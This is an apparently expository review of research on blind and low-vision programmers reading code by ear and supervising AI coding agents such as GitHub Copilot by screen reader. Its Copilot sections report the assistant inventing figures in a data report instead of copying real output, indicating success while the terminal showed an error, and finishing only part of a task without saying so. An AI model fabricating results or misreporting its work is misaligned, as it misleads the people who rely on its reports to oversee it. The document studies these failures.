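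The average task took 2 minutes 47 seconds with StructJumper and 4 minutes 28 seconds without it (p = .053, just above the usual .05 threshold). The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about zero to more than three minutes saved per task, so the tool may have saved a lot of time or hardly any. Participants were slower with it on 8 of the 21 tasks. In one of those cases, the participant took longer because they did a better job, finding all three conditions and double-checking them, when they had found only one without the tool.

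*Accessible AST-Based Programming for Visually-Impaired Programmers* (Schanzer, Bahram and Krishnamurthi, 2019) takes the idea further with CodeMirror-Blocks, a browser-based editor. An AST, or abstract syntax tree, is the nested structure that a computer builds from a program to run it. StructJumper uses a simplified version, while CodeMirror-Blocks lets the programmer move through the full tree, down to single numbers and variables, and describes each part in words instead of reading out its symbols. For a small function, the listener hears "add: a function definition with two arguments: a and b", followed by its level in the tree and its position among its neighbours. One shortcut collapses everything to the top level for skimming. Another reads out everything that contains the current item, which helps when a search has landed in the middle of a file.

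Thirteen programmers, 12 of them totally blind, tested the tool on two games of about 250 lines each. Their tasks were modelled on those for StructJumper, with a limit of five minutes each. The games were in Racket, a language few of the programmers knew. Schanzer and colleagues chose it because experienced listeners can be so fast with familiar code that a tool's effect doesn't show. One of the three researchers, who is blind, listens at well over 750 words per minute, more than twice the average top speed that Bragg and colleagues measured.

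Participants took about as long with the tool as in a plain text box, averaging 2 minutes 35 seconds and 2 minutes 28 seconds respectively. But they ran out of time on only 3 of 39 tasks with the tool, compared with 10 without it. Their average score rose from 2.18 to 2.46 out of 3, and they felt significantly better able to tell where they were in the code.

The higher score with the tool is a little misleading, because unfinished tasks scored zero and the improvement came from people finishing more tasks. People lost points for wrong or incomplete answers on nine tasks with the tool and six without it. On the finding tasks, they lost points because they searched for a word, reached a match and gave it as the answer without checking that it was the right place.

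### A grid in place of spaces

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque, Monsur and Billah (2022), in *Grid-Coding*, replaced the indented page with something like a spreadsheet. Each line of Python gets a row and each level of indentation gets a column. The cells that would have held blank spaces hold words that say what the line is inside. The faulty payment program would look like this:

| Line | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
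|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for payment in payments: | (padding) | (padding) |
| 2 | within for | if payment.approved: | (padding) |
| 3 | within for | within if | log_payment(payment) |
| 4 | within for | send_payment(payment) | (padding) |

In the correct program, the listener would hear "within for" and "within if" before the last statement. Here the "within if" is missing. Because row 4 contains its own context, the check doesn't rely on memory and works just as well when the "if" is sixty lines away. The number of rows also shows roughly how long the code is, and the number of columns shows roughly how deeply it is nested.

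Twenty-eight blind and low-vision programmers helped refine the design over two months, and 12 others, two of whom had low vision, tested it against a plain text editor. With the grid, they described the context of a given line correctly 100% of the time, compared with 64.58% with the text editor, and took less than half as long. They also made fewer indentation errors when writing code, averaging 0.09 per block with the grid and 0.92 with the text editor.

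The grid helped less with finding a mistake. Participants took 74 seconds to find and correct a syntax error with it and 92 seconds without it. Each editor was tested with only one such task, and the mistake was a plus sign with nothing on one side of it, which Python would have rejected. The code samples were also short, such as a program that checks whether a number is prime. A grid of several hundred rows may be harder to work with, and a programmer would have to listen to "within" many times on a line nested six levels deep.

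All three evaluations included a task about what surrounds a line, and the results point the same way:

| Tool | Participants | Accuracy without and with the tool | Average time without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructJumper | 7 | 2.0 and 2.7 points out of 3 | 5 min 1 s and 2 min 24 s |
| CodeMirror-Blocks | 13 | 1.85 and 2.23 points out of 3 | 2 min 56 s and 2 min 40 s |
| Grid-Coding | 12 | 64.58% and 100% | 2 min 55 s and 1 min 20 s |

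The tasks differed too much to compare the tools, and people may try a bit harder with a researcher's invention they have just learned to use. Still, three separate groups of programmers did better when the software announced what a line was nested inside. This suggests much of the difficulty with nesting comes from the software rather than from listening.

### Sounds and sliders

A tree or a grid still relies mostly on speech, which takes time, so researchers have tried shorter sounds. An earcon is a brief musical or abstract sound whose meaning the listener has to learn. A spearcon is a spoken phrase sped up until it works more like a sound effect than a sentence.

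*An Initial Investigation into Non-visual Code Structure Overviews* compared speech, non-speech sounds and spearcons for giving a quick overview of a program. The sound of a door opening might represent an "if", for example. According to Gandhi, speech was the most accurate, but participants preferred the non-speech sounds because they were simple and engaging. Only three of the 13 participants were non-sighted, so this preference may largely come from sighted people who found the sounds novel. Gandhi also describes a study of code made from blocks, in which speech again did best, spearcons sometimes matched it, and earcons always came last.

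Sound cues can still be useful for marking one simple event, such as reaching the edge of the grid or a line with an error, while the voice reads something else. Grid-Coding uses sounds this way. Sounds are much less suitable for conveying the whole structure of a program, because the listener has to decode each one and remember the sequence.

An earlier tree browser, which *StructJumper* builds on, used a clicking sound like a Geiger counter's to show how much was inside a branch. Users had mixed feelings about the sound. Only two of the 12 people who tested the browser were blind, according to a summary of *Nonvisual Tool for Navigating Hierarchical Structures*.

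Touch can show the structure of code while leaving the programmer's hearing free. The Tactile Code Skimmer, described in a collection from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, has motorised sliders that move to match the code's indentation. A programmer can feel the shape of several lines at once while the screen reader is silent or reading something else. Its designers gathered feedback from demonstrations and one in-depth session, so there are no figures for how well it works.

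AudioHighlight needs no new hardware. It marks up the structure of code with the heading tags that web pages use, according to a summary of *Addressing Accessibility Barriers in Programming for People with Visual Impairments*. Screen-reader users already know how to jump between headings, so they have very little to learn.

### Finding the part that matters

The tools were better at explaining where a line was than at helping people find it. In the StructJumper study, participants earned full marks on only 10 of the 28 finding tasks, with and without the tool combined. Their average score was about 2 out of 3 either way, although they were more than a minute faster with the tool. With CodeMirror-Blocks, people scored slightly higher on the finding tasks but took about 20 seconds longer. None of these studies gave the same tasks to sighted programmers, so we can't say how much of the difficulty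 comes from working by ear. Sighted programmers might also have struggled to find one step of an image-scanning program in 700 lines they had barely seen.

Finding code is also not completely separate from understanding it. In the study by Schanzer and colleagues, participants lost points on the condition tasks they finished only because they overlooked the effect of nested "if" statements. They had reached the right line and could presumably understand the words in it, but they had missed relevant code further up the file. Armaly and colleagues' participants largely avoided this problem because nearly everything they needed was within 22 lines.

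A diff helps someone reviewing an agent's work find the relevant code, because it leads straight to the changed lines. But it may show only a few lines around each change. If an agent edits one line inside three nested conditions, the reviewer still has to find out what those conditions are. A change to one method can also break another that the diff doesn't show.

Some of the workarounds also depend on knowing the code. StructJumper's users expected it to help most with unfamiliar code, because in their own programs they already knew which words to search for and which conditions applied where. Comments left as landmarks work only in files the programmer has already been through. An agent's code is unfamiliar to whoever asked for it, so a blind programmer who moves from writing code to reviewing an agent's work loses some of the best shortcuts and has more code to check.

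## Sighted programmers limited to sound

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah had 12 blind and 12 sighted programmers read, correct and write short Python programs, following the code only through a synthetic voice. Because both groups were limited to sound, comparing them makes it easier to see what screen-reader practice adds. The sighted group resembles people who may have to oversee AI by voice without years of that practice.

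### A server without a screen

Researchers typically limit sighted people to sound by blindfolding them. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah avoided this because of criticism of disability simulations, in which people briefly take on an impairment. Silverman argues in *The Perils of Playing Blind* that a brief blindfold imitates the first moments of blindness, before a person has learned to do anything without sight, so people who wear one assume that blind people's lives are as frustrating as their own time blindfolded.

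Silverman describes two experiments in which students poured water, sorted coins and found their way around a building while blindfolded. Afterwards, 52% of them rated the average blind person as less able than the average sighted person to live independently, compared with 32% of students who hadn't worn a blindfold.

In *Crip for a day*, people felt warmer towards disabled people after simulating impairments such as low vision and dyslexia. But they also felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless, and their attitudes to interacting with disabled people didn't improve. In *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, Ma and Mak (2022) describe the evidence that such programmes reduce prejudice as equivocal.

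Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah used a method called Task-Oriented Priming and Sensory Alignment (ToPSen), which presents the task to sighted participants as a technical constraint. They compared the task to writing scripts on a server that has no monitor and responds only in speech. Participants kept their eyes open and could look around the room or out of the window, but they couldn't see the code.

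The scenario is a little contrived, since people normally read a headless server's output on their own screen. The study also had no blindfolded group and didn't measure attitudes to blind people, so it can't show that the new framing avoids the harm Silverman describes. One of Silverman's objections still applies under the new framing, because a sighted programmer who has just started coding by ear is a beginner.

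### Results for experts and novices

Each group had eight experts and four novices. Participants rated their own skill in Python, and the researchers checked the ratings during the sessions. Everyone used the same plain editor in a web browser, which read out a line when the cursor moved up or down and a character when it moved left or right. After some training, they did three kinds of task:

- In the reading task, they predicted a program's output and described the context of one statement, meaning how deeply it was nested and what it was nested inside.
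- In the correction task, they found and fixed a syntax error, a mistake that stops Python from running the program at all.
- In the writing task, they turned an outline into working code.

| | Blind experts | Sighted experts | Blind novices | Sighted novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: accuracy on context | 79.65% | 77.4% | 46.25% | 41.65% |
| Reading: time | 140.6 s | 181.38 s | 190.89 s | 225.17 s |
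| Correction: time | 71.67 s | 96.45 s | 106.5 s | 237.33 s |
| Writing: time | 81.33 s | 131.5 s | 181.5 s | 254.83 s |
| Writing: errors per block | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 5.33 |

Knowing how to program mattered far more for understanding the code than being used to listening. Experts scored more than 30 percentage points higher than novices among both blind and sighted participants, while blind experts scored only about two points higher than sighted experts. All the experts predicted the code's output correctly, but only one of the four sighted novices did.

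Experience with audio made more difference to reading speed and to accuracy in writing programs. Sighted experts took about 30% longer than blind experts to read a program and made almost four times as many errors when writing one.

These differences are uncertain. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah give averages and standard deviations but no significance tests. I made a rough calculation from those figures, assuming that all eight experts in each group contributed to every average. None of the five differences between blind and sighted experts is statistically significant, though those in reading time and writing time come very close. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from blind experts scoring about 10 points lower than sighted experts to scoring about 14 points higher, so we can't conclude that the two groups understood the code equally well. Still, all five differences favour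 the blind experts, which is some evidence that practice helps.

The blind participants were also much older. Half of the blind experts were over 50, while seven of the eight sighted experts were between 26 and 30. Earlier tests found that listening speed falls with age among visually impaired people, so the blind experts may have been fast despite their age. But "expert" covers a wide range of experience, and some of them may have been programming for decades longer than the sighted experts.

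Three trials ran past the five-minute limit. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah counted these as failures and left them out of the averages, which makes whichever group they came from look faster than it was. Sighted novices averaged more than four minutes on the writing task even with any failed trials excluded, so they were probably the most likely to run out of time.

The explanation for the sighted experts' slower reading is also partly a guess. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah attribute the slower reading to extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort of handling the code rather than solving the problem, but they didn't measure cognitive load. The sighted experts might instead have been slower with the keys. Speicher and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Theoretical basis for code presentation*, similarly complain that there is no way to know whether tools for blind developers reduce cognitive load, or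 whether that is why they help.

### Overview first, or one statement at a time

Blind participants usually began by listening to the whole program from top to bottom, whatever the task. On this first pass, they noted how many lines the program had, which variables it used, where its loops and "if" blocks were, and roughly what it was for. Blind experts then went back to the one or two lines whose nesting was unclear and checked them character by character. Half of them had understood the logic by the end of the first pass and went straight to the variables to work out the output.

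Sighted participants tried to understand each statement before moving on. Most also memorised values they didn't need yet. One turned the list -7, 1, 9, -5, 4 into "719 and 54", and another asked, "How can I remember all of these values!" The effort was wasted, because they had to listen to the values again once they knew what the program did with them.

The groups also differed in how much code they could keep track of:

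| | Statements | Levels of nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Blind experts | More than 10 | 4–5 |
| Sighted experts | 6–8 | Up to 4 |
| Novices in both groups | 5–6 before they needed several listens | Up to 3 |

Two blind experts coped with 15 statements and six levels. These figures are approximate because they come from watching people work, not from a memory test. They also partly reflect strategy, since someone busy remembering "719 and 54" can hold less of the program's structure in mind. It would be useful to test whether sighted experts could handle more code if told to listen to the whole program first, which would take about a minute to teach. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah suspect that the difference comes from working memory, in which case the advice wouldn't help much.

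Experts in both groups talked to themselves, putting the logic into their own words as they listened. Novices mostly didn't. Two novices moved through the code character by character in silence and later said they had been confused.

### Counting spaces between two points

The editor skipped indentation when it read a line, so participants had to count the spaces themselves. To do this, they had to find the start of the line and the last space before the code, two cursor positions that Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah call anchor points. Some participants pressed Home to jump to the start. Others moved right from the end of the previous line, or left from the beginning of the statement.

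In the faulty payment program, the line that sends the money has ended up outside its "if" block. A listener using this editor would go to the start of that last line and press the right arrow, hearing "space" four times before reaching the "s" of "send". They would then have to do the same on the "if" line to discover that the two lines begin at the same level. Besides counting, the listener has to get to the right starting point, and a mistake there makes the count wrong.

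The editor causes this difficulty. NVDA can already report indentation as speech, tones or both. NVDA's *Make duration of indentation beeps configurable* describes a new setting for the length of the tones, which had been fixed at 40 milliseconds. In *LipCoder*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built audio tools for Visual Studio Code that play "do" for the first level of indentation, "do-mi" for the second and "do-mi-sol" for the third. One of their blind participants called such sounds "much more direct and less error-prone" than counting.

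So the experts, who scored nearly 80%, could probably have scored higher with better software. In the Grid-Coding study, the editor announced which part of the code's structure each line was in, and blind and low-vision programmers described that context correctly every time.

### Reading the code before running it

In the correction task, participants could run the program whenever they liked. Nine of the 12 blind participants read the code first. A tenth ran the program to find the error but then read the code before changing anything, explaining, "I need to understand first what the code is doing." Two blind experts found and fixed the error without running the program.

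Nine of the 12 sighted participants preferred to run the program first. Sighted experts then used a shortcut to jump to the line number in the error message. One said there was no need to read a whole program to fix a syntax error. That is correct, because Python finds syntax errors automatically and does it better than a reviewer listening for them.

But running the program first was less convenient by ear than these participants expected. Python's error message has several parts, including a caret (^) that points to where Python found the problem. The voice read this mark as "caret", so listeners couldn't tell where it pointed. Every sighted participant needed help navigating the error output.

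The important errors in an agent's work are often ones that Python doesn't report. The faulty payment program runs without an error message but sends unapproved payments. Three blind experts looked for errors of meaning as well as the syntax error, which is the right habit for this kind of bug. But the task contained only a syntax error, so it couldn't show whether reading first catches more errors of meaning.

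### A bracket that moved without a sound

Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah give an example of how a small slip grows when nobody hears it. A blind novice wanted to write a print statement followed by an "else". The novice typed both brackets first so that they would match, moved the cursor left to get between them, and typed "x":

```
if x < y:
    print(x)
```

The cursor was now just before the closing bracket. The novice pressed Enter to start a new line, and the bracket moved down with the cursor. The voice gave no sign of this, because it spoke only what the cursor passed over. The novice carried on and typed "else", leaving the program looking something like this:

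```
if x < y:
    print(x
    else)
```

The bracket was now in the wrong place, the indentation was wrong, and the "else" had no colon after it. The novice still believed the print statement was complete and would have been puzzled by an error message about it. A sighted programmer would probably have seen the bracket move.

Blind experts avoided this trap by checking where the cursor was before they pressed Enter. They checked the indentation before writing a new line, listened again to the last statement or two, and checked their position after every move. Some reviewed the whole program before running it. Sighted experts concentrated on the logic. Half reviewed the logic and nesting, usually after writing a line rather than before, and none listened to the whole program after editing it. Blind novices checked the cursor before an edit but not after it, so being used to audio isn't enough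 to produce the full routine.

Software could catch some of these slips. Kim and colleagues' toolkit plays a minor chord when the user presses Enter on a line with a syntax error, and a major chord when the line is fine. The moving bracket is harder to catch than it seems, because Python allows a bracketed expression to continue on the next line, so the program was still valid immediately after the novice pressed Enter. A tool that checked only the finished line would detect the missing bracket, but one that checked the whole program would play the major chord. Visual Studio Code's error sound, which Microsoft's *Listen Up, Visual Studio has a new feature* describes bringing to Visual Studio, would help only once there was an error. The simplest remedy might be for the editor to say "right paren" when a bracket moves to the new line.

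There is little evidence yet on how much such sounds help people find errors. Kim and colleagues tested their toolkit with five visually impaired programmers, who fixed every error in the debugging task with both the toolkit and their usual kind of setup. They took slightly longer with the toolkit (7.6 minutes versus 7.1).

Someone who only reviews an agent's work can lose their place in a similar way, though they won't displace a bracket. When Claude Code writes something new and the reading position jumps to the bottom of the window, the listener may think they are still hearing the diff they were checking.

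### Saying what sighted people see without noticing

The sighted participants' lapses mostly involved position and layout, which they normally take in without trying. One said he usually puts blank lines between groups of lines when he can see the screen, but never thought to do so when working by ear. Others left uneven spacing around operators, which they would have spotted at once on a screen. Blind programmers kept to their usual style, and one expert changed "result =0" to "result = 0" during a review.

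Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah worry that this causes trouble when blind and sighted programmers work together, since a sighted colleague may not think to mention the information a blind colleague needs most. They propose an editor mode for joint work that would show a summary at the top of the file, giving the number of lines, the deepest level of nesting and the kinds of statement it contains. The editor would also show each line's indentation as a number, state the cursor's line and level, and prompt the sighted person to describe things in words instead of saying "this line".

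They didn't build or test this mode, but its summary would not help a reviewer find the payment bug, because the correct and faulty programs both have four lines, one loop and one "if", and both reach their deepest level on the third line. The indentation numbers would help, because the number for the last line would be 4 instead of 8. A reviewer who heard only the summary might still miss the bug and approve the change with more confidence than before.

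For longer programs, Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah recommend dividing code into pieces of about 15 statements with three to five levels of nesting, roughly what their blind experts could manage. This seems a sensible limit to give a coding agent whose user will be listening, but dividing a program into many small methods also gives the listener more calls to follow.

### What the comparison leaves out

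The sighted participants never did the tasks with a screen, so we don't know how much worse they did than usual. The sighted and blind experts' reading times differed by 41 seconds, but both groups were listening. That difference partly reflects practice, mixed with the effects of age and experience, and doesn't measure how much worse one person would oversee AI without a screen.

Kim and colleagues come a bit closer, because they also gave their tasks to 20 sighted programmers who could use their sight. With Visual Studio Code, GitHub Copilot and Apple's VoiceOver, these programmers took 12.2 minutes on the debugging task and scored 91%, while the five visually impaired programmers took 7.1 minutes and scored 100%. The groups differed in experience, so this doesn't mean that losing the screen makes people faster. The sighted programmers were students or recent students with an average of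 3.7 years of Python, while one of the visually impaired programmers had 20 years of Python and could still read the screen from very close up. When the groups contain different people, experience can easily hide the effect of working by sound instead of sight.

Sighted programmers in that study did not want to replace the screen with sound, and several pointed out that "reading is faster than listening". But they liked short sounds for brackets and indentation, which made them "snap back to attention" when they were tired.

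A better experiment would have the same sighted programmers review some changes on a screen and others by ear, with the order varied. It would need to run for several weeks, because someone who approves an agent's work by voice every day would presumably improve, and might discover the overview-first strategy without help. The ToPSen sessions lasted only 60 to 90 minutes, including the training and interview.

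The material would also need to change. Every program in the ToPSen study had fewer than 30 lines, and the blind experts were near their limit at about 15 statements. An agent can easily change 400 lines across several files. None of the study's code came from an AI, and in the correction task all participants knew there was a mistake to find. A person reviewing an agent's change usually doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, and may stop listening carefully after the first dozen changes turn out to be fine.

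## Screen-reader users supervising GitHub Copilot

Chen and colleagues studied how 16 blind and low-vision programmers worked with GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code. After a tutorial, each participant spent about an hour on a programming task while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary while using Copilot in their ordinary work for two weeks, and 15 returned for a follow-up interview.

Thirteen participants were blind and three had low vision. They had between 1 and 21 years of programming experience and included software engineers, accessibility testers, two students and two masseurs. Some added features to a chat program, some analysed a data file and put the results in a report, and some fixed a calculator program. Chen and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that leading AI models couldn't solve them in one attempt, so participants had to work out what Copilot had got wrong.

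Most participants didn't finish their task. Of the twelve whose task had two requirements, one met both, seven met one, and four met neither. The four who worked on the calculator fixed between a third and nine-tenths of its failing tests.

The study had no matched sighted group. Four sighted engineers tried the tasks with Copilot beforehand. They took 20 to 30 minutes for the chat and data tasks and 40 minutes for most of the calculator's bugs. But they were all professionals with more than five years' experience, while some participants program as a sideline, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two groups comes from using a screen reader.

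### Where the time went

Participants worked for an average of 38.29 minutes, not counting the time Copilot was working. Reviewing its output took 11.73 of those minutes, more than any other activity. Writing prompts and choosing settings came next, at 7.51 minutes.

These figures come from the preprint. A summary of the published version, Chen, Qiu and colleagues' *Programmers Who Use Screen Readers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2026), gives a total for people and Copilot together of 43.12 minutes instead of 43.88, so the reviewing figure may also have changed slightly. The summary lists 10.69 minutes of manual coding, which means participants probably spent about as long checking Copilot's work as coding manually.

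Chen and colleagues counted finding the text as part of reviewing it, so some of the 11.73 minutes went to navigating the interface, such as pressing keys to reach Copilot's reply, rather than to judging code by ear.

### Four ways to review a change

Copilot offered four main ways to review its work: in the code editor, in a list of messages, in the plain-text accessible view, or by letting the screen reader read each reply automatically. Participants switched between them:

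| Where participants reviewed | Average number of times | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Code editor, before accepting the change | 2.1 | 2.6 minutes |
| Code editor, after accepting it | 2.6 | 2.5 minutes |
| Message list | 2.5 | 2.1 minutes |
| Accessible view | 3.4 | 3.2 minutes |

Automatic reading and a small diff in Copilot's inline chat, which opens inside the editor, account for the remaining minute or so.

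In the editor, participants heard each change in its place in the file, along with any comments Copilot had written to explain it. Sound cues marked the changes, and participants could move between them with keyboard shortcuts. One participant kept forgetting what the sounds meant. Another couldn't tell them apart at first, but knew the code well enough to guess whether a line was new, deleted or modified. That participant came to like the sounds. Guessing this way is riskier for someone reviewing code they have never heard before.

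The message list put each request and each reply in its own block. In browse mode, participants could jump between headings, buttons and pieces of code, so one participant came to prefer the list to the accessible view. Another, who never switched screen-reader modes in a program as complex as Visual Studio Code, found the list hard to understand. When Copilot worked through several rounds as an agent, it put all the results into one long block, and one participant had trouble finding what was new. Claude Code, another coding tool, has an output style that shortens replies but keeps error reports and warnings about destructive actions in full, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

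The accessible view was simpler. Participants could open it from the prompt box, read with the arrow keys, and close it to return to the same place. But some of the content was lost. Tables could appear as markup that was hard to interpret, and new text didn't appear until the participant refreshed the view. One participant found that the view included the changed code but not the names of the changed files, so a reviewer could approve a good change in the wrong file.

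Automatic reading needed no key presses, which suited short replies. But listeners could not skim long replies, and one participant would have preferred a single sound when the reply was ready.

A software update could in principle fix all of these complaints except the last one, because a long reply takes a long time to hear in any window.

### Old and new lines in one stream

A sighted reviewer can read only the green lines of a diff to see the new program, then look at the red lines to see what it replaced. A listener gets both versions mixed together. Suppose Copilot has changed how a program repeats a download:

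```
  for attempt in range(3):
-     result = fetch(url)
-     log(result)
-     wait(5)
+     result = fetch(url, timeout)
+     log(result, attempt)
+     wait(attempt * 5)
```

In Python, range(3) counts 0, 1, 2, so the new program waits zero seconds after the first attempt, whereas the old one waited five seconds after every attempt. This is probably a mistake. Each line sounds reasonable by itself, so to notice the mistake a listener has to combine the unchanged line at the top, the deleted "wait 5" in the middle and the new line at the end.

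One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that without being able to scan, "I have to remember what I just heard." The participant wanted a shortcut for switching between the old code and the new. A listener could then hear the new version as a continuous program, with the loop and the wait only three lines apart, but would still need to remember the old waiting time to know that it had changed.

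Participants also lost track of the changes. One said that when there were many, they didn't know how many were left to review. Another got lost because the editor jumped to the next change as soon as they accepted one, without reading out the line it had landed on. A sighted reviewer can lose track too, but can check by looking down the file. For a listener, the program could announce "change 4 of 9, five not yet reviewed". Visual Studio Code has since begun announcing an agent's questions in a similar way, as "Question 1 of 3".

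A spoken summary is another possible aid. In a scenario that Kim and colleagues wrote to illustrate their audio toolkit, a programmer asks for a summary of the changes and hears that there is one new function, with three lines removed and eight added. He is satisfied and sends off the code. Such a summary, like the file summary that Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah proposed, can sound the same whether or not the code is right. One of the toolkit's testers thought that Copilot with Apple's VoiceOver was better for reviewing suggestions in detail.

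### Two errors that participants missed

The first error occurred while a blind accessibility tester with ten years of programming experience was working on the data report. Copilot, in Agent mode, changed the code and ran it automatically. The participant moved between the editor and the message list to review the changes and Copilot's explanation of them. The message list indicated that the run had succeeded, but the terminal, in a third part of the window, showed an error. The participant didn't check the terminal until the interviewer pointed it out.

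Neither of the two views he was using would have given him a reason to check the terminal. Another participant said that the screen reader didn't clearly announce terminal output, so it was hard to know whether a command had run. A sighted programmer with the terminal open below the code might have noticed the error without looking for it, though nobody tested this. Most commands return a number that indicates success or failure, and a fairly simple remedy would be for Visual Studio Code to read that out, so the listener doesn't have to rely on Copilot's account.

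The other error involved two participants, one blind and one with low vision, who were also working on the data report. They ran an analysis, printed the results in the terminal, and asked Copilot to put that output into the report. Copilot inserted invented figures instead. Neither participant realised this until someone, presumably the interviewer, reminded them to check. They then spent a long time moving between the terminal and the report, comparing the figures to work out what had happened. "How can we verify it? It can lie," said the participant with low vision, who had 21 years of experience.

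An invented figure sounds just like a real one. If the terminal gives a correlation of 0.37 and the report gives 0.73, the listener can find the difference only by hearing both and remembering the first. Checking ten figures this way means switching between windows ten times, or switching less often and remembering more figures at once. Software can make the same comparison instantly, and Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants should do so. The blind participant had a better idea, to have the correct result written straight into the file. If the analysis program does this itself, Copilot never has to copy the numbers and so can't make them up.

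The interviewer's help made the results look better. The interviewer also told participants what Copilot was doing when they asked, which led one to joke, "You are my accessibility feature." No interviewer was there during the two weeks of ordinary use. The diaries from that period contain 16 satisfactory and 15 unsatisfactory cases, but Chen and colleagues had asked for notable experiences of both kinds, so these counts don't show how often Copilot failed. The diaries also leave out any errors the participants didn't notice.

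Participants did catch some errors without help. One described how Copilot had made a wrong assumption about how to process data, such as treating rows as columns. The program ran without an error message, and the participant found the mistake only by carefully reviewing the code afterwards.

### Asking Copilot to check itself

Six of the 16 participants asked Copilot to help check its own work. Three asked whether the code or its tests covered everything they should. Two asked what the code did, for example whether it handled incoming messages. The sixth asked how credible the output was.

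Asking Copilot questions is an indirect way to check its work, and its value depends on the question. A user who asks which line handles incoming messages can then listen to that line, so the answer saves searching but doesn't replace the review. If the user asks whether a report is credible, the answer gives them nothing to inspect. Copilot's answer could be that the figures are correct even if it invented them.

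Chen and colleagues don't report how often these self-checks were right. One participant combined them with other checks for visual interfaces. He had Copilot check its code and look at screenshots, checked the code himself, and then asked a sighted colleague, who could catch things they had both missed, to look at the result. Several participants also compared the functions Copilot used with existing code because they suspected it had made some up.

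Asking for a check might not reveal what Copilot had left out. One participant asked it to complete a whole report and learned only when someone told him later that it had done just the first part. He thought Copilot should have notified him.

### Asking first and accepting first

During the study, Copilot had three main modes. Agent mode could edit files and run commands, Edit mode was for changing files, and Ask mode was for discussion and changed nothing unless the user confirmed it. Participants used Agent mode most in the first session. Two weeks later, 12 of the 15 said they often used Ask mode, 10 said the same of Agent mode, and 5 of Edit mode.

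Chen and colleagues interpret this as a growing wish for control. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first counts how many times people used each mode and the second counts how many people said they used it often. People may also want more discussion in their own projects than in an hour-long task set by a researcher. But the interviews support their interpretation. One participant discussed a plan in Ask mode "before letting Copilot touch my files". Another avoided Agent mode because it edited files directly and he was "never sure if I've checked everything". A third let the agent write code but ran it himself, in a terminal he knew.

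According to the summary of the published version, participants' ratings of their own resistance to overreliance rose significantly over the two weeks (p = .02). But someone who accepts a report full of invented figures may still feel vigilant, so these ratings don't measure actual resistance.

Other participants accepted changes first and inspected them later. One found the replies of CLine, another coding agent, hard to review with a screen reader, so he accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code. This made it harder to notice what had changed. Participants using Copilot also reviewed code in the editor slightly more often after accepting it than before.

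Accepting changes before reviewing them isn't necessarily careless, because Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, can show what has changed and restore the old version. One participant used Git as a safeguard with Copilot, and another used its diffs to follow changes in the coding tool Cursor. Copilot also had an undo button, but many participants didn't know about it. One asked Copilot to undo its changes, which "seemed to work". None of this helps if the agent has already done something outside the files, such as sending the payments in the faulty payment program.

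### Knowing when to answer

To stop an agent in time, a person has to know that it is waiting for permission. When Copilot needed permission to run a command, the screen reader announced "Action required: Run command in terminal". It then went back to saying "Progress", as if Copilot were still working. One participant asked what the command was and whether he had to run it now. Another said that if she missed one of these brief status messages, she had no way of knowing what had happened.

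More messages wouldn't have solved this. When one participant tried to read the start of a reply while the rest was still arriving, his screen reader kept interrupting with "progress", and he had to go back and hear the same sentence again. Another did other work while Copilot was busy and wanted to hear from it only when he had to act. A sighted user can ignore a progress indicator in the corner of the screen, but a screen-reader user hears progress updates in the same stream of speech as the code.

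Microsoft has since changed several of the features that caused trouble. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) describes a sound and a desktop notification that alert users when the agent asks a question or needs confirmation. The accessible view now keeps the reader's place if they close and reopen it while a reply is still arriving. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that the cursor can also stay in place while someone reads terminal output in the accessible view.

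Other changes affect how much the user has to review. The February release hides Edit mode by default and rebuilds Ask mode as an agent, so users no longer have quite the same choice as Chen and colleagues' participants. It also adds a typed command that lets the agent run everything without asking, and warns that the user loses the chance to cancel destructive actions. A later release of Visual Studio Code puts diffs directly in the chat, which should mean fewer trips between views. It also notifies the agent when a background command finishes, times out or needs input. This may make the agent less likely to overlook a failed command, but the person may still hear only the agent's summary.

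Nobody seems to have repeated the study with these versions. Recent research on reviewing agents' work often assumes a sighted reviewer. *Rasoi* (2026), for instance, tests diagrams of how an agent has changed a program's structure, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracks where 44 people look as they use a coding agent repeatedly. Other AI developer tools also have screen-reader barriers, and *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) examines them across products.

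### Suggestions that arrive while someone is thinking

In an earlier study, Copilot kept offering participants help they hadn't asked for, the opposite problem from having to wait for it. For *The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers*, Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues (2025) observed ten developers, six with no vision and four with low vision, in sessions of about 90 minutes. The developers used Copilot to write a program that counts the days until someone's next birthday, then tested and debugged it.

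As the developers typed, Copilot offered ghost text, suggested code shown in faint letters ahead of the cursor. A sighted programmer can ignore it, but a screen-reader user has to hear at least part of a suggestion to know whether to keep listening, and can't listen to their own code in the meantime. One blind developer turned speech off for a while "so I can think", which also silenced any other screen-reader output. Another wanted a mode that let him write all his code without interruptions and fix the errors afterwards. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues call these breaks "AI timeouts".

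Some developers liked the interruptions. One was pleased when Copilot added checks for invalid input before he had thought about testing. The timeouts would therefore have to be optional, and a user might want them while writing but not while debugging.

Ghost text could also get into a program by accident. The Tab key accepts a suggestion, but screen-reader users also press Tab to move around the interface. One blind developer thought he had just accepted a suggestion this way but wasn't sure. Accepting a suggestion by accident is worse than approving a change without understanding it, because he hadn't meant to approve anything. Using a different key, or having the editor announce each accepted suggestion, would remove most of the risk.

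The same developer found it tiring to move between the code and the chat. He had to press F6 and Tab several times to reach the chat, and by the time he got back he had forgotten what he was thinking about. Another developer asked Copilot a question and couldn't find the answer, because the cursor was still on his question.

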